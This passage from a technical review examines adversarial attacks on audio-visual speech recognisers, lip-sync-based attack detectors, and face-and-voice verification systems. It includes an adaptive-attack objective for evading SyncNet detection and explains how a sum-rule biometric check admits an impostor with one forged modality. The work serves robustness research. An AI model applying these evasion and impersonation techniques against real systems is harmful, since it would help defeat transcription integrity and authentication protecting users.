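Clean lip video also gives only limited help against an attack on the audio, because some sounds look alike on the lips. In the GRID command "place blue at B two now", for example, the letter name "B" looks almost identical to "P". Most of LipNet's errors were confusions between such sounds.

An attacker who alters the sound to change "B" into "P" only has to overcome the evidence in the sound, because the video adds almost nothing to the margin, described earlier, between the two letters. The audio-visual recogniser is then hardly safer than one that uses only sound. Changing "B" into "F" should be harder, because the clean video would not show the lower lip against the upper teeth, as "F" requires.

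If this reasoning is right, a single robustness score for an audio-visual recogniser doesn't show which kinds of error an attacker can still cause. A targeted attacker can often choose a harmful phrase that matches the mouth movements in the video. An untargeted attack will tend to cause errors that the lip movements can't rule out, unless the perturbation is large enough to outweigh the visual evidence. Researchers could test this by attacking only the sound and sorting the errors by whether the wrong word looks like the right one on the lips.

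### Later recognisers

Audio-visual recognisers have changed a great deal since 2019. *Listening and Seeing Again* (2025) describes two widely used ones. AV-HuBERT first learns how voices and mouth movements correspond from video without transcripts. Auto-AVSR trains on unlabelled video that existing speech recognisers have transcribed. A non-exhaustive search found no adversarial attacks on either.

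Some newer lip readers rely on large language models. *VALLR* (2025) first predicts speech sounds from the video, then converts them into words. *Lip Reading Across Languages* (Tapu and Mocanu, 2025) feeds visual features into a pretrained language model. Context can help such systems distinguish words that look alike. Their behaviour under attack is hard to predict, because if a perturbation makes a wrong but sensible sentence slightly more likely, the language model might reinforce the error.

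The attack literature contains little on this question. A 2025 survey by Wen and colleagues summarises 25 attacks on models that handle sound or video. Of these, 16 target speech recognisers and none targets a lip reader.

Designers often test new recognisers against noise and blocked views rather than deliberate attacks. *AD-AVSR* (2025), for example, adds background noise at several levels, the worst louder than the speech, and covers or degrades parts of the lip video. Such tests can still indicate which stream matters more. *Watch or Listen* (2023) found that the recognisers it examined depended largely on the sound and used the lip video mainly when the sound was corrupted. An attack on the lip video alone might therefore do little harm while the voice is clear. An attack on the sound would target the stream these models use most, and its effect on the transcript would depend on whether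 they use the lip video when the sound contains a computed perturbation, as they do when it contains noise.

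## Do lip reading's gains in noise extend to adversarial sound?

Lip video greatly reduces transcription errors in loud noise, but nobody has yet shown that it also helps against adversarial sound. A non-exhaustive search found no published test that compares a sound-only recogniser with one that also receives lip video on the same adversarial sound. Indirect evidence suggests that lip video gives some protection, probably less than in noise, and very little when an attack replaces a word with one that looks the same on the lips.

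### What lip video adds in noise

Engineers compare the loudness of speech and noise with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of the speech}}{\text{energy of the noise}}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal energy. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times as much energy as the noise, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times as much as the speech. Word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors too. If a recogniser turns two spoken words into five wrong ones, it makes two substitutions and three insertions, which gives a rate of 250%.

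*Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Shi, Hsu and Mohamed, 2022) tested AV-HuBERT on LRS3, a collection of TED talk clips, after adding babble made from 30 overlapping recordings. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Kim, Yang and Chang, 2026) used the same collection to test Llama-AVSR, which passes sound and lip features to a language model with eight billion parameters. Its noise mixed speech, music and other sounds, so the two recognisers' scores in noise aren't directly comparable. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

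| SNR | AV-HuBERT, sound only | AV-HuBERT, sound and lips | Llama-AVSR, sound only | Llama-AVSR, sound and lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 10 dB | 2.6 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 5 dB | 5.1 | 2.6 | – | – |
| 0 dB | 15.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| −5 dB | 62.3 | 16.6 | 25.8 | 9.5 |
| −10 dB | 97.5 | 34.9 | 75.7 | 23.6 |
| −15 dB | – | – | 103.8 | 37.2 |

Adding video of the lips barely improves recognition of clean speech, but at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB it cuts the errors of both AV-HuBERT and Llama-AVSR by more than half. The sound-only scores for AV-HuBERT come from a separately trained version, while those for Llama-AVSR come from the same model with the video left out. This could in principle exaggerate the benefit of video for Llama-AVSR, though leaving it out barely increases errors on clean speech.

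The gain from lip video also depends on the kind of noise. When one other person talked over the speaker at −10 dB, lip video cut AV-HuBERT's error rate from 81.7% to 11.4%. Shi and colleagues explain that the lips show which of the two voices to transcribe, which sound alone does not.

All of these gains are measured against a recogniser that has only the noisy sound. *Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates on LRS3 from lips alone of 28.7% for AV-HuBERT and 26.2% for Llama-AVSR. Comparing these with the table shows that AV-HuBERT would have done better without the sound at −10 dB, and Llama-AVSR at −15 dB.

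Jain and colleagues also tested AV-HuBERT on speech from video calls, where people talk less clearly than on a stage. At −10 dB it got 82.0% of words wrong with both streams and 69.5% with lips alone. At −5 dB the combined recogniser was ahead again, with 57.9% of words wrong. Noisy enough audio can therefore make a combined recogniser less accurate than lip reading alone, even without an attacker.

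### How training produces the benefit

A recogniser trained only on clean speech learns little from the lips, because the sound is easier to learn from and soon brings the loss close to zero. Shi and colleagues therefore used noise augmentation, mixing noise into a random quarter of the training clips at 0 dB. The sound in those clips is poor evidence of what was said, so the loss stays high and the updates strengthen any lip features that lower it.

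Adding noise at every stage of training cut the average error rate in noise from 28.2% to 10.3% for a smaller AV-HuBERT fine-tuned on 30 hours of transcribed speech. The error rate on clean speech barely changed, from 4.0% to 4.1%. The same change cut the sound-only version's error rate in noise from 46.3% to 33.3%. That is a much smaller proportional improvement, which suggests that the training improved the model's use of the lips as well as its handling of noisy sound. Jain and colleagues found a similar improvement on LRS3 at −10 dB, where the error rate fell from 78.6% to 30.8%.

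Modality dropout removes the sound or the image entirely during training. In AV-HuBERT's first stage of training, which needs no transcripts, the model has to fill in hidden stretches of a clip. When dropout also removes the sound, the model has to do this from the lips alone. Hsu and Shi's *u-HuBERT* used this method to train one model that can transcribe from sound, lips or both.

Dropout can also bias recognisers towards sound, so that they do poorly when video frames are missing, according to research cited in *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026). That paper also tested six trained recognisers without sound. Four that had trained only on the combined task failed almost completely, while AV-HuBERT and another recogniser that had been trained to transcribe from lips alone did much better.

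### Why the benefit might carry over

An attack on the sound leaves the mouth shapes in the video unchanged, and these rule out many false transcriptions. For example, "place" begins with closed lips, so the video is evidence against any replacement that begins with open lips. A recogniser that has learned to use this evidence in background chatter might also use it when an attack corrupts the sound.

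The results with a competing voice best support this argument. A second speaker adds a fluent wrong sentence, much as a targeted attack is meant to, and the recogniser still got nearly nine words in ten right when it could use the first speaker's lips. But Shi and colleagues had trained it on overlapping voices, not on adversarial sound. An attacker can also choose words that match the first speaker's lips, which a second speaker doesn't do.

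### Why a quiet perturbation is different

Unlike ordinary noise, an adversarial perturbation is designed to change the recogniser's decision. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) tested how well a classifier built on HuBERT, the sound-only model that AV-HuBERT extends, could identify the intent of a spoken command. The classifier was right every time on clean recordings and 99.67% of the time with random noise, but 69.67% of the time under an adversarial perturbation.

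An attack can do this kind of damage at an SNR where ordinary noise is almost harmless. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a PGD attack at 20 dB raised the error rate of Deep Speech 2, an older sound-only recogniser, from 10% to 46%. The attack on live speech by Xie and colleagues, described earlier, was equally quiet. Sound-only AV-HuBERT had an error rate of 2.6% in babble at 10 dB, which has ten times as much energy relative to the speech as these attacks.

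Recognisers seem to rely more on the lips when the sound is noisy, but an attacked recording isn't noisy in the usual sense. Cappellazzo and colleagues measured this shift with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a word's score is 0 with neither stream, 6 with sound alone, 2 with lips alone and 7 with both. Adding the sound first raises the score by 6, and adding it second raises it by 5, so its Shapley value is the average, 5.5. The value for the lips is 1.5, so the sound's share is 5.5/7, or 79%.

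The researchers applied this method to many small pieces of each stream in the six recognisers and added up the sizes of the contributions. The lips' share grew with the noise, but the sound still contributed 38–46% even at −10 dB. The balance depended mainly on SNR, and at any given SNR, how hard a clip was to transcribe made very little difference. If the same holds for adversarial sound, the recognisers would still rely mostly on the corrupted sound when the perturbation is at 20 dB.

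That is only an inference, since they did not measure Shapley values under attack. A perturbation might disturb the sound features so much that the later layers respond as they do to loud noise. But an attacker who knows this can look for perturbations that don't trigger that response. In the larger models that Hussain and colleagues attacked through the sound, their combined attack increased attention to audio in every layer.

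Manually increasing the influence of the lips can make a model less accurate on clean speech. Kim and colleagues computed each prediction with and without the video, then pushed the answer away from the sound-only prediction. With a fixed push of moderate strength, Llama-AVSR's error rate fell from 23.6% to 20.3% at −10 dB but rose from 0.95% to 1.14% on clean speech. They therefore added gates that vary the push from one piece of text to the next.

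One gate depends on the disagreement $J$ between the two predictions, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{(J-0.35)^2}{2\times 0.15^2}\right).$$

The push is at full strength when $J$ is 0.35, where noise has typically begun to make the sound-only prediction unreliable. If an attack on the sound pulls both predictions to the same wrong word, the disagreement is close to 0 and the gate cuts the push to about 7%. Kim and colleagues designed the gate for noise and did not test it on attacks, but this example shows how a sensible response to noise can fail when the sound is wrong and the two predictions agree.

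Noise training may not transfer well either. Jain and colleagues trained AV-HuBERT on LRS3 alone and tested it on video calls with noise at 10 dB. The version trained with noise got 69.5% of words wrong, against 39.0% for the version trained without it. When they added more varied speech to the training data, noise training no longer hurt performance. If a recogniser can overfit to one kind of noisy recording, its gains on babble are a poor guide to how it will perform on a perturbation unlike its training data.

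### "Pat", "bat" and "mat"

The sounds "p", "b" and "m" all start with closed lips, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look nearly the same. "Cat" looks different because the lips stay open. Suppose a speaker says "pat" and the recogniser must choose among these four words. It multiplies each word's probability from the sound by its probability from the lips, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows two attacks of equal strength on the sound, one towards "bat" and one towards "cat".

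| Word | Lips | Sound attacked towards "bat" | Combined | Sound attacked towards "cat" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pat | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| bat | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| mat | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

A sound-only recogniser outputs the attacker's word under both attacks. Adding lip reading defeats the attack towards "cat", and the combined answer is still "pat". Against the attack towards "bat", lip reading makes the result slightly worse, because excluding "cat" raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.80 to 0.84.

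Even the protection against "cat" has a limit. The lips make "pat" 33 times as likely as "cat", so an attack on the sound succeeds if it makes "cat" more than 33 times as likely as "pat" in the sound, for example by giving "cat" a probability of 0.98 and "pat" 0.02.

Real recognisers don't multiply probabilities this neatly, and they also use the rest of the sentence. How much the lips can rule out also depends on the kind of speech. AV-HuBERT's error rate from lips alone rose from 28.7% on TED talks to 78.4% on video calls, where an attacker would presumably have much more freedom.

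### Comparison with people

People also hear better in noise when they can see the speaker's lips, and their improvement is a rough standard for how much a recogniser could gain. *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Lin and Harte, 2024) measured recognisers' gain in decibels, as the extra noise a recogniser with lip video could take before it made as many errors as its sound-only version made at 0 dB. Across three recognisers and two datasets, the gain ranged from 2.3 to 6.1 dB, which means the noise could be about 1.3 to 2 times as large in amplitude.

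In a 2001 experiment they cite, which used different recordings, people gained about 6 dB from lip reading at a reference level of 10 dB. None of the three recognisers gained that much at the same level. Auto-AVSR had the lowest error rates but gained only 3.7 dB on one dataset and 2.5 dB on the other, so a low error rate doesn't show that a recogniser uses lip movements well.

In their 2024 abstract *Multimodal Integration in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Schweitzer, Montagnini and colleagues reach a similar view of AV-HuBERT. They used methods from the study of human perception to compare it with people, and their preliminary results led them to call its integration of sound and lip movements "mediocre". The abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

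Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that AV-HuBERT responded much as people do when the sound and lips gave different syllables, and that it gave more answers blending the two when the sound was noisy. Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, gave the model 25 clips with the sound "ba" and lips forming "ga". It answered "da" for 17 of them (68%). Of 44 people who each watched one clip, 21 (48%) gave that answer. With so few clips and people, the difference could be due to chance.

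These findings don't contradict those of Schweitzer and colleagues, since a model can share people's illusions without matching their accuracy in noise. They do weaken the claim that clear sound always dominates, because the lips changed most of the answers even though the 25 clips had no added noise. But the lips can change an attacked recogniser's answer without correcting it. If someone says "ga" and a perturbation makes the sound resemble "ba", the recogniser might answer "da", which is still wrong.

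### The experiment that would settle it

Ma, Petridis and Pantic attacked sound and video together, so their results can't isolate the effect of clean video of the lips. Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021) also attacked an audio-visual speech recogniser in *DARE*, which is the most likely place to find a comparison where only the sound is attacked, if anyone has published one.

A direct test would start with three recognisers built from the same pretrained AV-HuBERT, one using sound, one using lip movements and one using both. All three would train on the same transcripts, and the two that use sound would train with the same noise. Much of this already exists, because Shi and colleagues have released their code and models. For each of the 1,321 LRS3 test clips, researchers would compute a perturbation against the sound-only recogniser at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, then give the same perturbed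 audio to the combined recogniser.

A better score for the combined recogniser would not prove that lip reading protects it, because a perturbation made for an audio-only recogniser might fail to transfer to a different network. Researchers would need to repeat the attack using gradients from the combined recogniser, computed with the clean lip video as input. They would also need to run it with the video frozen on one frame. If the frozen video protected the transcript as well as the moving lips did, the protection would have come from some other difference between the networks.

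A pilot would take less work if it used the universal 0.64-second sound from *Muting Whisper* (2024), described earlier, because Llama-AVSR processes sound with Whisper's encoder. However, Llama-AVSR replaces the rest of Whisper with a different language model, so researchers would first have to check that the sound still works without video.

The results should include error rates under random noise at each SNR and the error rate from lips alone. Suppose that at 20 dB the attacked sound-only recogniser gets 46% of words wrong, the lip-only one 29% and the combined one 35%. Adding lip reading would have reduced the errors, but using the lips alone would have reduced them further. Sorting the errors by lip shape, as suggested earlier, would show how many of the remaining errors come from words that look alike on the lips, such as "pat" and "bat".

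The measure Lin and Harte used would put noise and attacks on the same scale. If lip video provides a 4 dB gain both in babble and against the attack made for the combined recogniser, the benefit carries over in full. If the gain against the attack is only 1 dB, the attacker can cancel it by making the perturbation 12% larger.

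## Can a mismatch between lips and sound reveal an attack?

A mismatch between lips and sound can reveal an attack when the attacker doesn't try to hide the mismatch. In the main published test, a score for the match between voice and lips separated attacked clips from clean ones fairly well. A non-exhaustive search found no test against an attacker who also tries to keep that score high.

A detector only has to raise an alarm, not recover what the speaker said. The system can then reject the clip, ask the speaker to repeat the sentence or pass the clip to a person. Disagreement between sound and image is therefore more useful to a detector than to a classifier. If the sound indicates a guitar and the frame a cello, a detector can raise an alarm without deciding which to trust, a decision the classifier has to make.

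### Measuring synchrony

Ma, Petridis and Pantic built their detector on SyncNet, a network from Chung and Zisserman's *Out of time* that finds lip-sync errors in television. One half of SyncNet takes five frames (0.2 seconds) of video of the mouth. The other half takes 0.2 seconds of sound, described by 13 numbers for each hundredth of a second. Each half turns its input into a list of 256 features, and the distance $d$ between the two lists measures how badly the sound fits the mouth.

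Chung and Zisserman trained the network on several hundred hours of BBC news. In a genuine pair, the mouth and the sound came from the same moment. To make a false pair, they shifted the sound by up to two seconds within the same clip, so the face and voice stayed the same and only the timing was wrong. The loss was proportional to $d^2$ for a genuine pair and to $\max(m-d,0)^2$ for a false one, where $d$ is the distance between the network's embeddings of the mouth and the sound. Training therefore reduces $d$ for genuine pairs and increases it for false pairs until it is at least $m$.

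To score a clip, the software compares each five-frame window of video with sound from up to one second earlier to one second later. It averages the distances at each time offset $k$ over the whole clip, which gives $D(k)$. Averaging matters because some windows contain only silence. Chung and Zisserman found the right offset from a single window 81% of the time, and from a whole clip more than 99% of the time. The synchronisation confidence is the gap between the median and the smallest distance:

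$$c=\operatorname{median}_k D(k)-\min_k D(k).$$

Suppose the average distances at seven offsets are 13, 13, 12, 7, 12, 13 and 13. The confidence is the median minus the minimum, 13 − 7 = 6, which is about what Chung and Zisserman report for clips with a clear match. If a perturbation raises the smallest distance from 7 to 10, the confidence falls to 3. When the sound is unrelated to the mouth movements, the distances are similar at every offset and the confidence is close to zero.

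Ma and colleagues gave each clip to SyncNet as well as to the speech recogniser. If SyncNet's confidence that the lips and sound matched fell below a threshold, they treated this as a sign of attack. The recogniser needs no retraining.

### How well the score separates attacked clips

Raising the confidence threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more clean clips. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean clips wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

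Ma and colleagues ran the attacks on LRW words and GRID sentences described earlier. They also counted partly targeted attacks, in which at most half the words in the transcript differ from the attacker's sentence. The ranges cover different perturbation budgets.

| Attack | Speech | Effect on the recogniser | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Single words | 10–38% of words still right | 0.83–0.99 |
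| Iterative FGSM | Single words | 0–0.07% of words still right | 0.77–0.90 |
| Partly targeted | Sentences | 42–100% of attacks succeed | 0.74–0.84 |
| Fully targeted | Sentences | 2–77% of attacks succeed | 0.83–0.90 |

The iterative attack does more damage than FGSM and is harder to detect. With the smallest budgets for sound and video, the model still got 38.27% of words right under FGSM, and the detection AUC was 0.83. Under the iterative attack, it got almost no words right, and the AUC was 0.77. The iterative attack usually alters the clip less because it doesn't move every input value by the full budget, as FGSM does. With the largest video budget, its change to the video had an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.66, compared with 3.46 for FGSM.

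The search also aims each change at the weaknesses of the recogniser, which is a different network from SyncNet. SyncNet's score presumably falls as a side effect, which would be weaker for a smaller, better-aimed perturbation. The AUC of 0.99 comes from the loudest attack, whose peak was about 11% of the recording's peak. Ma and colleagues note that the added noise is easier to perceive at larger sound budgets, so a listener might notice the attacks that are easiest to detect without needing a detector.

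Forcing the model to output a whole chosen sentence takes a louder perturbation than forcing half of one. At one pair of perturbation budgets, the partly targeted attack succeeded 78% of the time, and the detector's AUC was 0.78. The fully targeted attack was about 3 dB louder and succeeded 19% of the time, and the detector's AUC was 0.84. An attacker who needs to change only a few words is therefore more likely to escape detection.

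These were joint attacks, so they don't show how well the detector would work against an attack on one stream, but the FGSM results are a hint. Quadrupling the sound budget raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.98, while quadrupling the video budget raised it only to 0.90, with the other budget at its smallest in each case. A sound-only attack would probably lower the confidence too, but by an unknown amount.

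### How many alarms would be true

Even with an AUC of 0.8 or 0.9, nearly every alarm can be false, because most clips that reach a real system are clean. For example, a detector might be right 75% of the time on both attacked and clean clips. This roughly matches the sentence results for partly targeted attacks, where the average F1 score (which combines missed attacks with false alarms) was 0.68 to 0.75.

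Suppose one clip in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 clips, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 75 of them. It also flags a quarter of the 99,900 clean clips, which is 24,975. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{75}{75+24{,}975}\approx 0.3\%.$$

Someone checking the alarms would review about 334 clips for each attack found, and the detector would still miss 25 attacks. If half the clips were attacks, 75% of its alarms would be correct.

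If one clip in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches the same 75 attacks, it could flag only 75 clean clips, or one in 1,332, if half its alarms were to be true. The AUC doesn't show whether SyncNet could do this, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, most of which allow far more false alarms. To tell, we would need the share of attacks caught at a very low false-alarm rate, which Ma and colleagues don't report.

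### Genuine clips with low confidence

False alarms may be more common outside the two test collections. Nayak, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation*, measured SyncNet's confidence on the television series *Heroes*. Confidence averaged 3.6 for the original English and 1.9 for the German dub when the speaker was on screen, and 1.5 in both languages when the speaker was off screen. Published averages for clean clips are higher, at 6.93 for LRW and 7.68 for GRID. A threshold that works on GRID would therefore probably flag much of the original English version as well as the dub.

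A constant delay between sound and picture is easier to handle. If the sound arrives half a second late, the smallest distance occurs at a different offset but is still small. Chung and Zisserman show a synchronised clip and a clip whose sound runs ahead of the video, both with a confidence of about 6 to 7. A delay would set off an alarm if it were longer than the one-second search range, or if the detector also required an offset near zero. Uneven timing is a bigger problem because no single offset fits the whole clip. When Nayak and colleagues shifted short stretches of speech by a few hundredths of a second, SyncNet's distance score worsened sharply, while 70 human raters were much more tolerant of the shifts in the sound.

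SyncNet's scores also vary more on short videos, and an LRW clip lasts only 1.16 seconds. A spoken command of one or two words would give the detector just as little footage to average over.

A newer comparison suggests how badly the score can work on unfamiliar material. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) used SyncNet to look for deepfakes, which are videos with replaced speech or artificially generated mouth movements. It flagged about 80% of the fakes, but it also flagged 238 of the 320 real videos (74%), so a flag was very weak evidence that a video was fake.

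Their own detector compares the voice and the lips frame by frame. It accepted 99% of real videos and flagged about 95% of fakes made with methods it had seen in training, but only 83% of those from an unfamiliar generator. These results may not carry over to adversarial perturbations. In a deepfake with new speech, the sound differs from what the person said on camera, whereas in an attacked clip a listener still hears the original words, and they match the lips. A detector that has learned to find real mismatches may therefore find none.

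### An attacker who knows about the detector

The attacks on Ma and colleagues' recogniser were not designed to evade SyncNet. This is the easiest case for a detector, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They bypassed all ten of the detectors they studied, which were built to catch attacks on image classifiers. One was a second network trained to tell attacked digits from clean ones, and it was 98% accurate against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and attacked both together. This succeeded every time, with perturbations only about a tenth larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

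An attacker could treat SyncNet the same way, because it is also a neural network and supplies gradients. For a sound-only attack, let $c$ be the confidence and $\tau$ the alarm threshold. The attacker would look for a perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|\le\epsilon_a}\;L\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\,x_v),\,y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\tau-c(x_a+\delta_a,\,x_v)\big).$$

The first term is the recogniser's loss, as before, and the second is a penalty for setting off the alarm, weighted by $\lambda$. If the threshold is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, a perturbation with a loss of 4 and a confidence of 3 scores 4 − 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 3. One with a loss of 3.5 and a confidence of 5 has no penalty and scores 3.5, so the search ranks it higher even though it damages the transcript less. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a similar weighted sum to test detectors for images.

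The penalty stops at the threshold because raising confidence further would waste part of the perturbation budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises an earlier test for this kind of waste. That test's attack raised the scores of many detectors when it needed to fool only one, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner likewise found that using the most obvious loss often made detectors seem more effective than they were.

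In a sound-only attack, the video is unchanged, so SyncNet's features for the mouth are fixed. To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep the altered sound's features close to them at the right offset while changing the transcript. An attacker who also controls the video has more freedom, because they can move the mouth features towards those of the altered sound.

However, the limit may leave an attacker plenty of room. At 16,000 samples a second, each hundredth of a second of sound contains 160 samples, which SyncNet's input condenses to 13 numbers. Many changes to the waveform would barely affect those numbers. Ma and colleagues' recogniser takes the waveform itself as input, so an attacker might be able to mislead it through details that SyncNet never receives. SyncNet also has no access to the transcript, so its confidence doesn't fall if the recogniser outputs "cat" while the speaker's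 lips close for "pat".

Nayak and colleagues raised SyncNet's distance by 1.5 with a one-step attack on the video that changed pixels by 3 brightness levels. That increase is about the difference between clips that people judged well and badly synchronised. The reverse attack, meant to lower the distance, had almost no effect, and they suggest this is because genuine clips already have nearly the smallest distance possible. This doesn't make the detector safe, because an adaptive attacker only has to keep the distance from rising too much. They also didn't try an attack with many steps, which could correct the overshooting they saw with large steps.

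Ma and colleagues' method was inspired by an earlier detector for sound-only recognisers, whose later defeat is a reason for caution. That detector, introduced in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), transcribes part of a recording separately and checks whether the result agrees with the transcript of the whole. The paper reported that the detector resisted adaptive attacks, but according to *WaveGuard* (2021), a later attack defeated it with very little extra perturbation by including several of the detector's possible settings in the loss.

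Evading a consistency check could make a black-box attack less effective. Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared four attacks on event classifiers and found that those which transferred better to other models left the sound and image features less alike. They then designed an attack to push the features apart. If making the features less alike is what improves transfer, an attacker who keeps them alike to avoid detection may lose some transfer. But the evidence comes from only four attacks, all of which altered both streams.

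### Comparing what the lips and the sound say

A more direct check is to transcribe the sound and the video separately and compare the words. Bohacek and Farid did this for deepfakes in *Lost in Translation*, using a speech recogniser and a lip reader. The same check should suit attacks on speech recognition, because it looks directly for a wrong transcript rather than for a side effect in another network.

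*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) applies the idea to sound alone, by giving the same recording to several different recognisers and checking whether their transcripts disagree. It first converts the transcripts to pronunciations, so that different spellings of the same sounds don't count as a mismatch. But an attacker who alters the recording alters the input of every recogniser, and can try to fool them all at once. An attacker who can alter only the sound can't change a lip reader's output, because that depends only on the video.

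The two transcribers have to be separate because a combined audio-visual recogniser can use one stream to fill in what is missing from the other, which hides the mismatch (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024, *DiMoDif*).

The check works less well on deepfakes when the altered part is shorter. Koutlis and Papadopoulos measured how much the two transcripts differed and flagged clips where the difference was large. The AUC was 0.93 on a collection of fully altered videos, 0.78 on a second with only some passages altered, and 0.63 on a third whose altered passages were, on average, half as long as those in the second.

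Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fake Video Detection by Audio-Visual Consistency*, compared transcripts in much the same way. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.96 when only the video was fake. When only the sound was fake, it fell to 0.69, while a synchrony check on the same clips scored 0.78. They attributed the lower score to the quality of the cloned voices, which the speech recogniser could still transcribe accurately. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is designed to make the recogniser transcribe the wrong words.

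The main difficulty is that lip-reading models make many mistakes on clean video. AV-HuBERT's error rate from lips alone was 28.7% on TED talks and 78.4% on video calls, so the lip and audio transcripts often differ even without an attack. On a TED talk, an attack that empties the transcript or replaces the whole sentence would still be noticeable, but one that changes a single word probably wouldn't. On a video call, even replacing the whole sentence might go undetected.

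If the video is untouched, though, the check sets a firm limit on a sound-only attacker. Suppose a speaker says ten words, the lip reader gets three of them wrong, and the system raises an alarm when more than five words differ. The attacker can run the lip reader in advance but can't alter its transcript, so to avoid the alarm, the target sentence can differ from that transcript in at most five places. The attacker could still copy the lip reader's three mistakes and change five of the other words, making eight of the ten words wrong without raising an alarm. A more accurate lip reader would leave fewer mistakes to copy and allow a stricter threshold.

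Comparing lip shapes instead of words would cause fewer false alarms, since a lip reader that writes "bat" for "pat" would no longer count as disagreeing with the sound. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* describes a related check for deepfakes, which tests whether the mouth shape fits sounds such as "m", "b" and "p". But an attacker who alters only the sound could then swap "pat" for "bat" without triggering the check, and lip video already does least to prevent swaps of this kind.

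These limits are inferred from how the method works, not from experiments. A non-exhaustive search found tests of transcript comparison on deepfakes and ordinary noise, but none on computed perturbations, whether or not the attacker knew about the check.

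## Can speaker and identity systems be fooled through voice or face alone?

Yes, a system that adds a face score to a voice score can accept an impostor who convincingly fakes just the face or just the voice. Most of the evidence comes from fake faces and fingerprints rather than computed perturbations of a voice. Systems that detect who in a video is speaking can also fail when an attacker alters only the picture. The one published attack on their sound had almost no effect, but it was allowed only tiny changes to the audio.

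### Three tasks

When someone claims to be Anna, a verification system checks whether they are. An identification system picks the person from a list of enrolled people, without a claim to start from. Active speaker detection determines whether a visible person is talking at each moment, without identifying them.

Verification and identification both rely on embeddings, which are lists of features like those SyncNet compares. Here a network learns to give similar lists to two recordings of the same person's face or voice. Shon, Oh and Glass (2018), in *Noise-tolerant Audio-visual Online Person Verification using an Attention-based Neural Network Fusion*, used 512 numbers for a face and 600 for a voice. They compared embeddings $e$ and $e'$ by cosine similarity:

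$$s=\frac{e\cdot e'}{\|e\|\,\|e'\|}.$$

For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when their directions are unrelated.

A verifier accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine users. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

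An identification system compares a person with everyone enrolled and usually picks the highest score, which gives an attacker more chances to match. If one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers wrongly passes, a stranger compared with 1,000 people has about a 63% chance of matching at least one. An attacker who only needs to pass as someone on the list can target the closest match, while one who needs to pass as a particular person must match that person better than anyone else enrolled. Each enrolled person acts as a class, so the earlier argument about margins also applies.

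An attacker may try to raise a verification score above the threshold to impersonate someone, or push it below the threshold to lock out a genuine user.

### Adding the scores or requiring both

Suppose a bank's app checks whether a user is Anna by scoring how closely their face and voice match hers. One version accepts the user if the two scores add up to at least 1.0. The other requires each score to be at least 0.5.

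| Person | Face | Voice | Sum rule | Both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6, accepted | Accepted |
| Impostor, nothing forged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4, rejected | Rejected |
| Impostor with a forged voice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1, accepted | Rejected |
| Anna, with her voice attacked | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1, accepted | Rejected |

Under the sum rule, the forged voice makes up for the wrong face. The both-must-pass rule stops this impostor, because the voice can't change the face score of 0.2.

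The last row shows that the both-must-pass rule's protection has a drawback, because it also makes Anna easier to lock out. An attacker only has to lower her voice score from 0.8 to just under 0.5, which loud music near her phone might do. Under the sum rule, the score would have to fall below 0.2.

The forged voice and the attack on Anna both give a total of 1.1, so the sum rule gives the same result for both. Checking the separate scores doesn't always help. An impostor with a forged face might score 0.9 for the face and 0.2 for the voice, almost the same as Anna when her voice is under attack. A bank that can fall back on a PIN will probably prefer to reject both.

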